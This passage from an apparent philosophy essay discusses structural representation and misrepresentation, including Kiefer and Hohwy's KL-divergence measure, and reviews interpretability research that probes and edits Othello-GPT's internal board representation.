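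### Maps, thermostats and firing pins

Some critics deny that such structures are representations. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, takes up the philosopher William Ramsey's demand that anyone who calls part of a system a representation explain what the part does that makes it function as one. It isn't enough for the part's state to go reliably with some external condition. The position of a gun's firing pin reliably indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include the pin for that reason, but nobody thinks a gun represents its trigger. Facchin calls such parts receptors and regards them as mere links in a causal chain.

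The most demanding account of structural representation that Facchin knows of, due to Gładziejewski, has four conditions. The structure must resemble its target, the resemblance must guide action, and the system must be able both to use the structure when the target is absent and to detect the structure's errors. Facchin argues that some receptors satisfy all four, and that structural representations are therefore mere causal links, as receptors are. Such a link can break without misrepresenting anything, as a gun's firing pin does when it jams. If place cells work like firing pins, a rat that takes a wrong turn has malfunctioned, and saying that its map is false adds nothing.

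Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had already answered an earlier version of this argument. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the temperature changes, and its shape at 33°C is closer to its shape at 34°C than to its shape at 17°C. The relations between the shapes therefore mirror those between the temperatures. If someone altered the strip so that its shape at 33°C was closer to the one for 17°C, the thermostat would work as well as before, as long as the new shape still switched the furnace correctly. Its success depends on each shape separately, not on the relations between them. But a rat that plans with chains of cells would get lost if someone rearranged the relations between the cells in this way.

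They draw a second contrast, between a driver who turns at familiar landmarks and one who follows a satellite navigation system. The first driver reacts to the surroundings, while the second depends on what the device has stored. The device can also work out a route before the journey begins.

According to Artiga, the two sides disagree partly because they use different definitions of structural representation. Facchin is right that detectors such as the cricket's cell qualify under the loose definition, but not under the stricter one, which requires a system to use the relations between its states. But Artiga doubts that the stricter definition is enough to support the argument from maps. That argument holds that maps are clearly representations, so anything the brain uses in the same way must be one too. Theorists can exclude more detectors by adding requirements, such as a rich structure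 or use when the target is absent. But these requirements may then be what makes a structure a representation, while the correspondence contributes little, and the structures that meet them may have too little in common to form a scientific kind.

Lee and Calder defend the analogy by comparing it to the way biologists classify organs. A heart is a pump because it moves fluid mechanically, as manufactured pumps do, and by the same reasoning a structure that does the job of a map is a representation. This argument is persuasive for a system like Camp's chains of cells, but less so for a list.

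We can explain a rat's wrong turn without settling what counts as a representation. If changing the relation between two cells changes the rat's route in the predicted way, and the new route fails only in mazes where that relation doesn't hold, the mismatch explains the error. It is harder to say what the map got wrong. Facchin (2024), in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, separates the question of why something is a representation from why it represents one thing and not another, and points out that Gładziejewski offers his conditions as an answer only to the first question. A structure could meet all four conditions without our knowing whether it represented distances or habits. To settle that, we need something like Shea's history of success.

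### How a system could detect its own errors

A rat can't see the maze from above to compare it with its map, so it isn't obvious how it could meet Gładziejewski's condition about detecting errors. Lee and Calder think the outcome of behaviour is enough for the rat to meet this condition. When a rat fails to reach its goal, its map changes to match the maze better. They treat detecting an error and correcting it as a single condition, because it is hard to see how anyone could observe detection without correction.

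Mamak and Miłkowski propose that a system can check its representations against each other. The same surroundings usually affect it through several channels, each with its own partial correspondence to the world, and a conflict between channels is a sign that at least one is wrong. For instance, a rat's place cells may indicate that it is near the end of a corridor while its whiskers meet no wall. The rat has no direct access to the truth, but it can use consistency as a substitute. They hold that a structure counts as a representation only if the system can check it in this way. They doubt that a frog's bug detector meets this condition, because amphibians that eat dummies instead of insects don't seem to register a conflict between the detector and the signals from their tongues.

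The disoriented mice could have used the features on the walls to detect when their map was off by half a turn. Even on the first day, they used these features to tell the two chambers apart, but apparently not to check which way they were facing. A conflict between two sources of information can therefore reveal an error only if some process compares them. After a wrong first dig, the mice often went on to dig in the right place. This need not mean that they had detected an error in their map, because a mouse that finds one cup empty could try another without comparing its map with anything.

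Comparing channels also can't show which one is at fault, and it misses errors that they all share. If the mouse's sense of direction misleads both its place cells and whatever it checks them against, the two will agree and both be wrong. The proposal is plausible as a way for a system to find some of its own errors, but it seems too strong as a condition on having representations, because an inaccurate map can explain why an animal went the wrong way even if the animal couldn't have noticed the error. Shea's account doesn't require that an animal be able to detect its own errors.

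The requirement would also matter for Othello-GPT. Training corrects illegal predictions, but after training the network receives no signal that a predicted move was illegal, and its weights no longer change. If anything here meets Lee and Calder's condition, it is the network and its training program together. To meet Mamak and Miłkowski's condition, the network would need at least two sources of information about a square such as F3, and some later layer would have to respond when they conflicted.

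## Generative networks and misrepresentation as divergence

Mamak and Miłkowski's idea that a system can find its own errors by checking its representations against each other closely resembles one in machine learning. Some networks contain two sets of connections that ought to agree. One infers the causes of an input, and the other predicts the input from its causes. Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, treat disagreement between the two as misrepresentation. On their account, errors vary in size, and the network can reduce them without being given the correct answers.

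They write about the brain, which they assume constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces the errors in those predictions, either by revising its internal model or by acting on the world. But they take many of their tools from research on artificial networks and intend their account to cover networks that learn in a similar way.

### How a network can model the causes of its input

Image classifiers usually learn from labels that people supply. Kiefer and Hohwy think this kind of learning can't explain how representations get their content in the first place, because a system would already have to understand the labels. They turn instead to *unsupervised learning*, in which the input itself provides the standard for learning. In photographs of natural scenes, pixels form edges far more often than they would by chance, edges tend to form shapes, and shapes tend to form objects. If each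 layer of a network learns the regularities in the layer below, the higher layers can come to track objects without labels.

Such a network learns a *generative model*, which assigns a probability $p(e,h)$ to each combination of an input $e$ and a hypothesis $h$ about what caused it. This probability is the product of the hypothesis's prior probability, $p(h)$, and the probability of the input if the hypothesis is true, $p(e|h)$. A *recognition model* takes an input and outputs a probability $q(h)$ for each hypothesis. In the Helmholtz machine, a network design from 1995, the connections running down from the higher layers implement the generative model, and those running up from the input implement the recognition model.

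Kiefer and Hohwy's running example is a dog that is sometimes in its pen and sometimes out for a walk. Whether the owner is at home affects the dog's location, which affects where barks come from. A good generative model has a state for each of these causes, and the states influence one another in the same pattern. A model with no state for the owner would adjust more slowly when the barks moved, because it would treat the first few barks from a new direction as noise.

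According to Kiefer and Hohwy, the state for the dog represents the dog because of its role in the whole network, even though it doesn't resemble a dog. That role consists of which inputs the state predicts and which other states make it more or less probable. The state normally also correlates with the presence of dogs, but they regard this as evidence of its content, not as what gives it that content. On this view, nobody can settle what one state represents without settling what the others represent too.

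### The size of an error

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, $q$, departs from another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Kiefer and Hohwy measure misrepresentation as the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q(h)\|p(h|e))$. The recognition model outputs $q(h)$, and the posterior $p(h|e)$ is the distribution that follows by the rules of probability from the network's own generative model and the current input $e$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Since neither distribution is the truth about the world, the divergence does not directly measure how far the network's output is from that truth.

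Suppose the generative model gives the dog a 0.6 chance of being in the pen and a 0.4 chance of being out. A bark then comes from the direction of the pen. The model gives such a bark a probability of 0.3 if the dog is in the pen, and 0.05 if it is out, since some other dog might be barking. Multiplying gives 0.18 for the dog being in the pen and barking, and 0.02 for the dog being out and a bark coming from there anyway. Those add up to 0.2, so the posterior is (0.9, 0.1). But suppose the recognition model ignores the bark and still outputs (0.6, 0.4). Then

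$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. An output of (0.8, 0.2) would bring the divergence down to 0.04 nats, and (0.9, 0.1) would bring it to 0. (The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the original example gives 0.23 nats, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.)

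Like Cummins, Kiefer and Hohwy treat accuracy as a matter of degree. Their measure also accounts for confidence, unlike a count of wrong squares on a board.

A network usually can't calculate the divergence directly. To find the posterior, it would have to add up the probability of the input over every possible combination of causes. That is easy with two hypotheses, but 50 causes that are each either present or absent have over a quadrillion combinations. The usual solution is to work with a different quantity, the *variational free energy*:

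$$F = \sum_h q(h)\log\frac{q(h)}{p(e,h)} = \mathrm{KL}(q(h)\|p(h|e)) - \log p(e)$$

The middle expression contains only $q(h)$ and $p(e,h)$, which the network has, and it is an average over $q$, so the network can estimate it from a sample of hypotheses. The last term, $-\log p(e)$, is the *surprise* of the input. For inputs like the bark, which either occur or don't, surprise is never negative, so $F$ is never smaller than the divergence. In the example, $F$ is 1.92 nats, the sum of 1.61 nats of surprise and 0.31 nats of divergence. Changing the recognition model doesn't change the surprise, so any reduction it makes in $F$ is an equal reduction in the divergence. When the output reaches (0.9, 0.1), $F$ has fallen to 1.61 nats, and the network has corrected its error without anyone checking what is in the pen.

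### A good fit with the wrong causes

The correction worked because the generative model was right about dogs and barks. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that a divergence of zero guarantees only that the recognition model is accurate by the standard of the generative model, which may itself be wrong about the world. So they add an external measure, $\mathrm{KL}(p(h|e)\|c(h))$, where $c$ stands for the probabilities determined by the actual causes. An outside observer could calculate this measure in principle, but would rarely know $c$.

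The two measures can move in opposite directions. Let the original generative model be correct, so that $c$ is (0.9, 0.1) after a bark from the pen. Now suppose training changes the generative model instead of the recognition model, and the new version gives such a bark a probability of 0.2 wherever the dog is. A bark then carries no information about the dog, the posterior is (0.6, 0.4), and the recognition model's output matches it exactly. The internal divergence has dropped from 0.31 to 0 and the free energy from 1.92 to 1.61, the same drops that correcting the error would have produced. But the external divergence has risen from 0 to 0.31, and the network is as wrong about the dog as it was before.

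Its predictions are also no worse, because both versions of the model predict a bark from the pen on 20% of occasions, which is the true rate. If the network's only input is whether that bark occurs, it fits its input perfectly but misrepresents the cause.

Kiefer and Hohwy know that this can happen in principle. They therefore reject a measure that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 1983, which compares only the inputs a network predicts with the inputs the environment produces. But they think that in real cases the chance of matching the input with the wrong structure of causes is "negligible". Real systems have richer input than a single bark. If the network also had visual input from the pen, barks from there would tend to coincide with the sight of the dog, and a model in which the two are unrelated would predict this badly. They expect such pressure to make the internal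 measure track the external one over time, since the world in effect supervises the learning.

That is too optimistic as a general claim. Suppose a network learns from pictures of discs whose size and brightness vary independently, each following a bell curve with the same spread. It could have one state for size and another for brightness, or it could have one state that runs from small and dim to large and bright and another that runs from small and bright to large and dim. These mixtures also vary independently, and a model built on them would generate the same pictures equally often. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves more generally that for any model with several independent causes, infinitely many others mix the causes together and produce the same distribution of inputs, so more pictures would not help to tell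 them apart.

Learning the right causes may still be possible in practice, despite the theorem. As the paper points out, real data may have further structure, and a network's design may favour models that suit it. But then the network would succeed largely because of its design, and a good fit alone is weak evidence that it has the causes right. An animal can also learn about causes by acting, unlike a network trained on a fixed set of pictures. If it dims the lamp, only one state has to change in the first model of the discs, but both have to change in the other. Kiefer and Hohwy's theory gives action a role, so their optimism is more reasonable for brains than for most trained networks.

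Even a correct generative model will sometimes lead to a false conclusion. At dusk, a system may infer that a dog is a sheep because that is the more probable explanation of what it sees. Both divergences could be zero in such a case. Kiefer and Hohwy compare this to marking one's position wrongly on an accurate map, rather than having a map with the wrong structure. They argue that a system with the right structure will rarely make such mistakes, so their measure also indicates how often it selects false hypotheses on average, though not whether a particular conclusion is false.

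### Internal content and an outside target

Shea, like Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, ties representation to success in dealing with the world. Kiefer and Hohwy instead want a theory on which content depends only on what goes on inside the system, a position called *internalism*. Their main reason is that people can imagine finding their way around a city that doesn't exist, and no dealings with that city could have given their thoughts content. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that an internal model represents, in the first instance, a hypothetical world with a certain structure, which may or may not be the actual one.

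Like Cummins's isomorphic structures, a generative model always matches the hypothetical world that has exactly its structure, so error seems impossible. Kiefer and Hohwy concede in a footnote that if a model represented only that world, it could not misrepresent anything, and arguably would not represent anything either. They reply that misrepresentation needs an independent standard of comparison. In perception and action the standard is the actual environment, but it could also be a world described in a story.

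The reply works, but it limits the internalism. The network's organisation may fix how its model represents dogs, but it can't also determine that the model has to match the actual dog. That depends on what the system uses the model for, or on where its input comes from. So Kiefer and Hohwy end up with a position close to Cummins's, in which content is internal and something else selects the target.

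The external measure raises a related problem. A divergence makes sense only between two distributions over the same hypotheses, so measuring one requires deciding which state of the network corresponds to which state of the world. If the network's states are paired with the wrong locations, an accurate distribution of (0.9, 0.1) will count as a misrepresentation of 1.76 nats. Millikan's objection to Cummins applies here too. Kiefer and Hohwy answer that the structure as a whole has to settle the pairing first. They provisionally require a mapping between model and world that preserves the connections among causes, and only then compare the probabilities.

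The same point helps against Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), who argue in *Enactivism and predictive processing* that KL divergence measures information and not representational content. They argue that it amounts to a measure of covariance, and two things can vary together without either representing the other. This is a good objection to deriving content from the divergence, but Kiefer and Hohwy derive it from the network's structure. They say explicitly that a prediction can be in representational error only if it already has content.

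Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, in *A tale of two densities*, dispute that there is an internal model. In their version of the theory, an organism's brain states encode its best guess about the causes of its input, but not the generative model, which the organism's behaviour as a whole brings about. If so, no structure in the brain corresponds to $p$, and nothing there could mirror the world well or badly. They allow that the map-like reading accurately describes some other theories of the brain. It seems the natural reading of a Helmholtz machine, where a researcher can point to the connections that hold the generative model.

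### Ignorance as a kind of error

Since causes don't determine content on this account, the disjunction problem doesn't arise in its usual form. But a simple network might have only one state for both dogs and sheep. When it applies that state to a sheep, it seems to be failing to distinguish the two rather than making an error, because a sheep is either a dog or a sheep.

Kiefer and Hohwy argue that the network is still in error. Suppose most of the dogs in a district weigh around 20 kg and most of the sheep around 70 kg. A network with two states can represent both peaks in the distribution of weights. A network with one state, which they assume would use a single bell curve, will put its peak between them, perhaps at 45 kg, where there are hardly any animals. It will therefore predict its input less well in the long run, even if it does no worse on a dark evening than a network that distinguishes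 dogs from sheep. In Cummins's terms, the error is forced. A network can also make the opposite error and fit its model to accidents in the data, which Kiefer and Hohwy liken to spilling ink on a map and taking the blots for features of the landscape.

They conclude that there is no deep difference between ignorance and misrepresentation. An untrained network represents nothing definite and becomes more determinate gradually, which blurs the line between having no representation and having a false one. The distinction still matters for correcting a particular mistake, because a researcher can switch a network from its "dog" state to its "sheep" state only if the network has both states.

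### From theory to trained networks

So far the measure seems to have had more influence on theory than on the study of trained networks. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) cites it as an account of what makes internal states correct or incorrect. *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) uses the same breakdown of free energy into divergence and surprise in a theory of how minds revise their models. Work on learning rules, such as *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints*, treats free energy as a quantity to minimise. Low free energy at the end of training would show that a network's inferences agree with its own model, but not that the model is right.

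Othello-GPT would be an awkward test case for the internal measure because it has no separate recognition and generative models of the board. Neither its training nor Hinton and Sejnowski's measure depends on what structure produces the predictions.

The external measure is easier to adapt because researchers know the real board. They could compare the board with the probabilities that a probe gives for each square, but they would have to reverse Kiefer and Hohwy's order. If F3 is certainly black, $c$ gives white a probability of zero, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|c)$ is infinite if the probe gives white any probability above zero. The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(c\|p)$, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the true colour. If the probe gives black a probability of 0.3, the divergence is 1.2 nats. Some of this may be due to the probe's error and not the network's.

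## Reading Othello-GPT's board and telling probe error from network error

How much of such a divergence comes from the probe can depend on how researchers built it. The first linear probes for Othello-GPT were wrong about at least a fifth of the squares, and nearly all of those mistakes turned out to come from the probes rather than the network.

The list of moves shows directly which squares have discs on them, because a square fills when a player moves there and never becomes empty again. Colours are much harder to track, because a disc can change colour many times and a single move can flip discs several squares away. A person would keep a board and update it after each move. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Othello-GPT can't do this, because it processes all the moves in parallel and has only a fixed number of layers to work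 out the colours.

### The first probes

Li and colleagues took their championship games from two online collections, of 7,605 and 132,921 games, and used four fifths of them for training. The players were trying to win, so their moves reflect strategy as well as the rules, while the 20 million random games reflect only the rules. To check whether the network had simply memorised games, they also trained a version on 20 million random games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games it had not seen, this version's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

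They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes three weighted sums of the 512 activations, one for each answer, and outputs the answer with the largest sum. A two-layer probe first computes a set of intermediate sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and takes weighted sums of the results, so it can respond to combinations of activations. These are the lowest error rates that Li and colleagues found at any layer:

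| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes do better than that even on the untrained network, because its random settings preserve some information about which moves have occurred. Adding a second layer to the probe hardly helped on the untrained network but helped a great deal on the trained ones. Training must therefore have produced something that the two-layer probe could detect. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

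### Mine and yours

Nanda doubted this conclusion. While looking for individual units with a clear role, he found one in layer 5 that seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black usually plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases the unit was responding to D1 belonging to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

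Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. At the best layer, these probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached at most 75.0%, and guessing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game gave 61.8%. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

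A short calculation shows why the change of question matters so much. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $1$ if it is black's turn and $-1$ if it is white's. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose the activations encode $m$ and $t$ separately, and a linear probe computes a score that should be positive for black and negative for white:

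$$am + bt + c$$

The disc is black when $(m,t)$ is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. Both scores must be positive, and they add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. The disc is white when $(m,t)$ is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. Both of those scores must be negative, and they also add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative. No choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ works, because $c$ can't be both positive and negative. A two-layer probe can combine $m$ and $t$ in the required way, and Nanda suspects that the original probe did this.

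The linear probe could still identify which squares were occupied. About 47% of them were, so a probe that found every disc but guessed its colour at random would be wrong about 23.5% of squares. The black-and-white linear probes had a similar error rate. Anyone who attributed their errors to the network would have concluded that its internal board was wrong about at least 13 of the 64 squares. When the researchers probed for "mine" and "yours" instead, about 98% of the errors disappeared, even though the network was unchanged.

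Researchers disagreed in advance about this outcome. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, predicted that the two-layer probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, thought the representation was truly non-linear. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that calculates gravity, with a unit that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. The encoding would look non-linear to someone probing for distance, but Newton's law uses the squared distance.

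The choice of terms also affects what errors to expect. If the internal board records discs as "mine" and "yours", a single mistake about whose turn it is could reverse every disc at once, whereas the same mistake would leave all the colours correct if the board records them as black and white.

### Probes that compute the answer themselves

The first linear probe was too weak for its task, but a probe can also be powerful enough to compute the board itself from traces of the moves. If Nanda's guess is right, the two-layer probe did a little of this computation by combining whose disc it was with whose turn it was. Li and colleagues also found that their probes became more accurate as they added intermediate units, which could mean that the larger probes decoded the network's representation better or that they computed more themselves.

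Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, offer a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

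Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random one, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the larger probe's intermediate units from 1,000 to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

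Critics have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that it is too unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that all success on a control task comes from the probe, since the activations may contain the information the task requires.

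High selectivity doesn't seem enough to show that Othello-GPT's activations encode the board, although a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes it to show that activations encode a property. A probe that is bad at memorising random labels could still be good at calculating which discs have flipped, so the probe might be doing that calculation itself. Li and colleagues' untrained network is a more relevant control, because it too preserves traces of the moves, and the two-layer probe could not turn those traces into a board. It is still imperfect, because a trained network may contain partial results that are much easier for a probe to complete.

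Researchers can also design controls for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main comparison did better than their controls. In Othello, a probe could similarly rely on the move number, since squares fill up as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues' baseline of 61.8% measures how accurate that shortcut is.

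### Probes with structure

An ordinary linear probe for the whole board has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Nothing connects the direction for "F3 is mine" with the one for "F4 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe in which such directions share their parts. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square $s$ and a vector $f_c$ for each state $c$, along with a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix $B$. Its score for a square being in a given state is

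$$r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

The vector for "mine" is therefore the same on every square. This probe was about 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary one. When the researchers compressed the ordinary probe to a similar size using a standard method that ignores squares and colours, its accuracy fell to 85%. This suggests that the smaller probe stays accurate because of the division into squares and colours, not just because the original directions were redundant.

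The learned vectors also reflect the layout of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its neighbours. The distance between two squares, in rows and columns, accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. To see how much of this came from the probe, they trained a control probe on artificial activations that encoded each combination of square and state as a random vector. Distance then accounted for 24% of the variation, so some of the apparent geometry comes from the design of the probe and the statistics of Othello positions. The control probe was 99% accurate on its own data, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

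These results bear on whether Othello-GPT has a structural representation in the strict sense or only 64 separate indicators. The activations seem to contain relations that mirror those between squares. But Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that the network uses this structure, and a probe can't show that it does.

### Why a probe's score can't reveal a false board

Cao and colleagues compared the two designs under identical conditions. The linear probe read 99.37% of squares correctly and the tensor product probe 99.20%. Their test set had 174,000 positions, or about 11 million squares, so even the linear probe gave about 70,000 wrong answers. Some of these must be candidates for misrepresentation, where the probe correctly reads an internal board that is wrong. But the researchers scored the probes against the real board, so a correct reading of a wrong internal board counts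 as a probe error, just as a misreading does.

johnswentworth and Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, connect this to the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activations that represents horses sometimes appears in response to a cow at night, a researcher looking for the pattern that appears if and only if there is a horse will pass over it, or decide that it stands for several things. johnswentworth and Petersen argue that methods based on correlation do not address misrepresentation at all. As an approach that does, they discuss Millikan's, which here means asking what training optimised the pattern to do, though johnswentworth is not sure that it is the right one. One reader replied that there is also "mismeasurement": a researcher's tool may extract a cat detector that responds to raccoons, although the network's own cat detector does not.

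Training a probe on the true board can even hide the network's errors. Suppose Othello-GPT internally represents the wrong colour for F3 in 100 out of 10,000 positions. A probe that always reports the internal colour will be 99% accurate. A second probe also uses traces of earlier moves, which let it give the true colour in 60 of those 100 positions. It will be 99.6% accurate, so training will favour it and the researcher will choose it, although it hides 60 of the network's 100 errors.

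The problem is less severe for a simple probe. If the internal board is right in 99% of the training positions, the direction that best fits those positions will probably be close to the one the network uses. The probe will then often output the wrong colour when the internal board is wrong. So a probe trained on true boards can pick up a misrepresentation, but its score doesn't distinguish the network's misrepresentations from the probe's misreadings.

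The philosopher Fred Dretske's concept of information has a similar limitation, because a state can carry the information that F3 is white only if F3 is white. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something required carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. By contrast, Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, includes misrepresentation among three criteria for saying that a language model represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour on its own, so a test for representation can leave misrepresentation out. Even if that is right, explaining a particular illegal move still requires finding out whether the internal board was false.

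Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game, and it can be hard to tell whether such errors lie in the probes or the network. They offer two explanations. Othello-GPT may have a simpler way to find legal moves on a nearly full board and so not need a perfect representation, or it may have developed that simpler way because it could not work out the board. Some of the labels may also be wrong. A player with no legal move has to pass, but the move lists in Cao and colleagues' data don't mark passes, so they replay each game to find out whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues describe treating black as "mine" on odd moves and white as "mine" on even ones. After an unmarked pass, that rule would give every disc the wrong label until the next pass. Passes are most likely when few squares are left, so wrong labels could account for some of the drop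 in accuracy.

### Checks on a suspicious reading

If two probes misread the network for unrelated reasons, they should rarely be wrong about the same square. At the error rates Cao and colleagues report, independent mistakes would coincide on only about 560 of the 11 million squares. If both probes were wrong on the same tens of thousands of squares, the errors would probably have a common cause, which could be a false internal board.

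But probes can have other things in common. Lee and colleagues found that even a compressed tensor product probe recovers nearly the same directions as separately trained linear probes, so the two designs should make many of the same mistakes. Probes can also share training data. Cao and colleagues warn that changing the random seed does not give them an independent sample, because all their games come from one small part of a larger collection. In that collection, one opening accounts for 10.78% of games when it should account for 25%.

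Agreement between probes is stronger evidence when they were trained on different data. Nanda trained one probe only on positions with black to move, then applied it to positions with white to move and swapped black and white in its answers. It worked fairly well, though less so in the corners. A researcher could similarly train a probe only on positions where Othello-GPT predicts exactly the legal moves, since its internal board is more likely to be right in those positions. The probe would then have less opportunity to learn to correct the network's errors.

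Such a probe would be most useful on positions where the network fails. If wrong readings are noise in the probe, they should be about as common when Othello-GPT predicts a legal move as when it predicts an illegal one. If they cluster around the illegal moves, and especially on squares where the misread contents would make those moves legal, the error is probably in the network's representation of the board. The positions compared have to come from the same stage of the game, since late positions may be harder for both the network and the probe.

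Probe accuracy for "mine" and "yours" rises through most of the network, so a wrong colour in layer 3 may be an unfinished calculation that later layers correct. The error can explain an illegal move only if it persists until the network uses the board to choose a move, or if a later layer reads the wrong colour directly from layer 3.

Interventions can show which directions the network uses. When Nanda and colleagues pushed activations along their probe's directions to change a disc's colour, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The later layers evidently respond to something close to what the probe reads. But this is an average over 1,000 positions, and the probe could still be wrong about F3 in the one game where the network predicts G3. To test the probe's reading of F3, a researcher has to edit that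 square in that game.

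## Othello-GPT's illegal moves and its errors about the board

That test requires a game in which Othello-GPT makes an error. Such games are rare, though how rare depends on what counts as an error. Li and colleagues reported error rates of 0.01% for the network trained on random games and 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, but these rates cover only top predictions. A network with a faulty internal board can still have a legal top prediction. Wrongly treating an illegal move as legal raises the rate only if the network ranks that move above every legal one, and overlooking a legal move doesn't affect the rate.

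The figure of 7.1% by move 58, from Cao and colleagues, measures something else. The caption of their graph calls it the probability that the next move is illegal, but their appendix defines it as a running total. If the network puts a total probability of $p_t$ on illegal moves at move $t$, the curve shows

$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t} (1 - p_{t'})$$

The curve shows the chance that a game played by the network contains at least one illegal move by each point. It would rise even if every move were equally risky, so it doesn't show that illegal moves become more likely late in the game. Spread evenly over 58 moves, 7.1% is about 0.13% per move. Cao and colleagues also had the network play 1,000 games, sampling each move from the network's own probabilities, and 115 of the games contained an illegal move. The curve is lower than this 11.5%, probably because it averages only over games that are still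 legal at each point, and the riskiest games tend to drop out.

Li and colleagues' championship network had far fewer games to learn from, which seems enough to explain its higher rate of illegal moves (5.17%) without invoking human strategy. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same two collections. With all the random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. GPT-2, trained from scratch, had an error rate of 13.6% with 200,000 random games and 5.6% with the roughly 120,000 championship games. Championship positions may be easier to guess, since experts repeat one another's openings. When the fully trained models had to generate two moves at a time, their error rates on random games rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

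### Making the internal board wrong on purpose

None of these rates shows whether the internal board was wrong when the network made an illegal move. Li and colleagues instead made the internal board wrong and checked what the network predicted.

They begin with an unfinished game and choose a disc to change, for example E6 from white to black. They run the network up to its fourth layer and apply their two-layer probe to the activations for the latest move, and the probe reads E6 as white. Then they measure the mismatch $\mathcal{L}$ between the probe's output $p_\theta(x)$ and the altered board $B'$, and adjust the activations $x$ in small steps of size $\alpha$ to reduce it:

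$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Researchers train a probe in much the same way, except that they adjust the probe and leave the activations alone.

The network then computes its next layer from the edited activations, and it may undo the edit. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the probe reads the disc's original colour again one layer later. This can happen because each layer also uses the unedited activations for earlier moves. So they repeat the edit at every remaining layer, and in the example the network eventually stops restoring the disc. The starting layer also matters, because the earliest layers don't yet contain a reliable representation of the board, and editing only the last layers leaves too little computation for the edit to take effect.

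For an altered board with $N$ legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. They did this for 1,000 altered boards that could arise in legal play and 1,000 that could not. Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test with their simpler linear edits, and also tried removing a disc.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
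|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
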